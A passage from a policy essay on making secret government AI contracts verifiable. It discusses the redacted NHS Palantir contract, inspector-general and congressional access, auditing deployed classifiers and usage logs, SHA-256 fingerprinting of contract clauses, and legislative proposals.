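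Even public wording can be hard to interpret. The tests may look for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, said she could not define. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes her asking for requirements that contractors and "the relatively educated public" can understand. The clause covers purchases through GSA, so outsiders cannot use it to learn what is in the Pentagon's own "other transaction" agreements.

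### Publishing the contract with redactions

NHS England blacked out large parts of its 586-page contract with a consortium led by Palantir before publishing it. It chose the consortium in November 2023 to run the Federated Data Platform, which connects data across the health service. Digital Health News' *NHSE publishes heavily redacted Palantir FDP contract* (2024) reported that the contract appeared on the government register on 22 December with most of the section on protecting personal data blacked out.

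The campaign group Good Law Project counted 417 completely blank pages in the published version of Palantir's NHS data contract and took the first formal step towards suing (*A win in the fight for transparency over Palantir’s NHS data contract*, 2024). NHS England had pledged to upload a less redacted version by 11 March 2024 but missed the date (Digital Health News, *NHSE misses deadline to upload less redacted version of Palantir contract*, 2024). By 28 March it had published one that included key sections on personal data.

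Good Law Project says NHS England admitted in legal correspondence that the parties were still agreeing parts of the contract after signing it, including a section on personal data. Some of the redactions may therefore have covered unfinished text. OpenAI's Pentagon papers show only the heading of the "System Oversight" section, so readers can't tell whether that text was finished either.

Unlike AI companies' red lines, which restrict the customer, the NHS terms mostly restrict the supplier. NHS England's *Contract explainer* states that Palantir may not market NHS data, even in anonymised form, or train an AI model on it. Palantir staff outside the United Kingdom may not access the personal data on the platform. In an extreme event, the NHS can take control of the service. Anyone can now compare the explainer with what NHS England calls "a version" of the contract.

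In November 2026, campaigners used the published text to make an argument that nobody outside government could have made without it. The contract's first three-year term was due to end the following March, and the Financial Times reported that ministers were considering a two-year extension because a review had found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, replied that the contract already obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of bridging support if it ends.

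It did not change the outcome. Ten days later the government announced that Palantir's NHS contract would run until March 2029. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) still counted this as a victory because it set an end date. A new tender will start in late 2027, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). Ministers may have had better reasons than the one the newspaper reported.

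Redaction would probably remove more from a military AI contract than from a health contract. The definitions and exceptions would be removed first, and without them a reader can't tell how much a ban covers. A better rule would require the parties to publish every restriction with its definitions, and let them withhold only an exception that would identify a mission. They would also have to republish after each modification so that readers don't rely on terms that no longer apply.

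### Officials who can read everything

Some officials already have the authority to read these contracts in full. Congressional committees can request documents and subpoena them if refused. The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has a statutory right to the department's records. Either could publicly answer the five questions without releasing any of the contract text.

An inspector general's statement could tell the public more than it now knows about any of the Pentagon's AI contracts without naming a mission, command or security control. It might read: "The ban on domestic surveillance is in the signed agreement, as amended through October. The agreement does not define surveillance, and the department decides what it means. The company receives no usage records. We read the 400 prompts with the highest risk scores and found two that we could not reconcile with the ban.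 The department has since stopped that work."

Readers would have to trust the inspector general, whose independence has limits. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. The defence secretary can also block an investigation on national security grounds, but must then explain the decision to Congress.

Members of Congress may learn things they can't repeat in public. Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, already knew the answer when he asked James Clapper about the NSA, but secrecy rules kept him from publicly correcting Clapper. A committee that wants to report its conclusions should therefore agree with the department on which ones it may publish, before anyone knows whether they are embarrassing.

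The records may also be missing, in which case even an inspector with full legal powers would learn little. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon itself can get the data it needs to monitor these systems, since many are proprietary. They add that the department has sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians.

### Auditing the logs and the controls

To establish whether a classifier works, someone has to test the deployed system and examine its logs, because reading the contract isn't enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that outside experts use non-public information to verify AI developers' safety and security claims. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. To verify a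 ban in a contract, the auditor would need access to the customer's systems as well as the developer's.

The auditor would first confirm that the model and filters in use are the ones the company described. The auditor would then plant requests in the system, perhaps 200 that break the ban and 200 that resemble them but are allowed, count how many of each were blocked, and check whether an alert reached anyone with the power to act. This would largely answer the fourth question, and it would work equally well for OpenAI's claims about its safety stack and for the monitoring software on Claude Gov.

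Finding out what the customer did is harder. Suppose a command sends ten million requests a month, and an auditor reads 300 at random and finds no breach. If 1 per cent of requests broke the ban, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, but there could still be almost 100,000 breaches a month. To bring that limit down to 1,000, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 requests.

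Reading only the requests with the highest risk scores would save auditors time, but it would not reliably catch a programme split into small requests. Auditors would do better to choose a few whole projects themselves and follow them from start to finish.

Who appoints the auditor matters as much as the audit method, as Microsoft's review of its Israeli customer showed. Under GSA's clause, the government does the testing, and the March draft did not require it to disclose even its test data. A congressional committee could choose an auditor with security clearances, and the contract could require both parties to cooperate and let the auditor publish a conclusion that neither may edit. The Pentagon would have to agree to such a term, and it has little reason to unless Congress requires it.

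### Fingerprinting the signed text

SHA-256, a widely used public method, calculates a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, from a file. The hash is always 64 characters long, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody can work backwards from the hash of a long contract to its text, and SHA-256 is designed to make it practically impossible to find a second file with the same hash.

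The parties to a secret contract could use one as follows.

1. They put the signed text and all its attachments in a single file, and each keeps an exact copy.
2. They add a long random number to the file, so that nobody can find the text by hashing likely guesses.
3. They calculate the hash and publish it with the date and the modification number, somewhere neither of them can quietly alter it.
4. They do the same for every later modification, so that a missing number is noticeable.
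5. When someone later obtains a document through a lawsuit, a records request or a leak, they calculate its hash and compare it with the published one.

If the hashes match, the document is almost certainly the one the parties hashed. A mismatch is much weaker evidence. The document might be a draft, but it might also be a scan of the signed contract or a copy with one line blacked out.

A version of the method that works clause by clause solves the redaction problem. Suppose a contract has four clauses. The parties add a separate random number to each clause and calculate four hashes, *h*₁ to *h*₄. They then join these together, calculate the hash of the result, and publish only that final code:

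*R* = H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂ ‖ *h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)

H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". To prove the wording of clause 3 while keeping clauses 1, 2 and 4 secret, they release clause 3, its random number and the other three hashes. A reader calculates *h*₃ from the clause and its random number, joins it to the other three hashes and checks that the result is *R*.

This could have settled the dispute over modification P00003 within minutes of the release if the Pentagon had sent out the original file or the individual clause. Outsiders could have checked whether the fingerprinted text included "minimal refusal rates". Fingerprinting each clause separately would also let OpenAI prove that its published sentences are in the contract without publishing the rest.

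Fingerprinting could not show that the sentences mean what readers think they mean. Clause 3 may ban surveillance while clause 4 lets the customer define it, and a proof about clause 3 would not disclose clause 4. A valid fingerprint also doesn't show that a contract contains any restrictions, and the parties could sign a side letter without fingerprinting it. On its own, the method mainly answers the first of the five questions, and only after someone has released some text.

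### Letters and bills in Congress

Most of these arrangements need the Pentagon's agreement or a law. Members of Congress have so far relied largely on letters, such as Senator Warren's to Hegseth, which can't compel an answer. A committee subpoena can, so a request from a committee chair would be much harder to ignore.

Other proposals would write limits on the military's use of AI into law and leave the contracts confidential. Tillipman favours this approach. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and restrict autonomous weapons that kill without human authorisation, which are roughly Anthropic's two red lines. Outsiders would not need to know whether a contract included these limits, and the Pentagon could not negotiate them away.

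Even with a statutory ban, outsiders would have trouble finding out whether the military complied. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. People whom an AI system watched in secret would face the same obstacle. The ban would therefore work much better if it came with a duty to keep logs and let an inspector general read them.

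Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill might encourage a company's staff to tell a committee which documents to ask for, though it wouldn't entitle them to publish a classified contract.

In April, Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI. Such proposals might have a better chance as part of the defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. A modest provision could require the department to publish its usage restrictions and their definitions, give the full agreements to the armed services committees, and fingerprint every modification.

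### Security, cost and bargaining

The security objection is strongest against publishing logs or detailed audit results. Records that are harmless alone can be revealing together. GSA's final clause accounts for this by protecting records that together support "a material inference" about the government's non-public activities. This definition resembles a test Tillipman had proposed. If an auditor reported a jump in flagged requests at one command, an adversary might infer that the command was preparing an operation. A yearly conclusion covering the whole department would reveal much less. The objection hardly applies to fingerprints, or to a ban the company has already announced.

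Cost is a bigger problem for small vendors than for the companies in the Pentagon cases. The contractors' association PSC (2026) told GSA that the agency's June draft placed heavy compliance burdens on companies and unworkable duties on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. GSA then narrowed the duties that subcontractors inherit and capped one of the vendor's liabilities. Audit requirements could be limited in a similar way, with full audits only for the largest agreements or those on classified networks. Fingerprinting costs almost nothing, and publishing a few clauses costs little more than a lawyer's time.

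The bargaining objection is harder to answer. A customer may agree to a strict limit with one vendor only because other vendors won't find out and ask for the same. If every restriction were public, the Pentagon might refuse them all, leaving no restrictions for outsiders to check. A public standard clause could have a similar effect, since GSA's first draft would have overridden every vendor's restrictions at once.

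Secrecy hasn't obviously helped vendors win strict terms. Google negotiated in private and reportedly got the weaker wording "should not". If terms were public, a vendor could point to a limit the Pentagon had accepted from someone else, and staff and customers could see which company had settled for less. GSA dropped its broad licence after vendors and civil-society groups read the draft and objected, which they could not have done if the agency had negotiated it one contract at a time.
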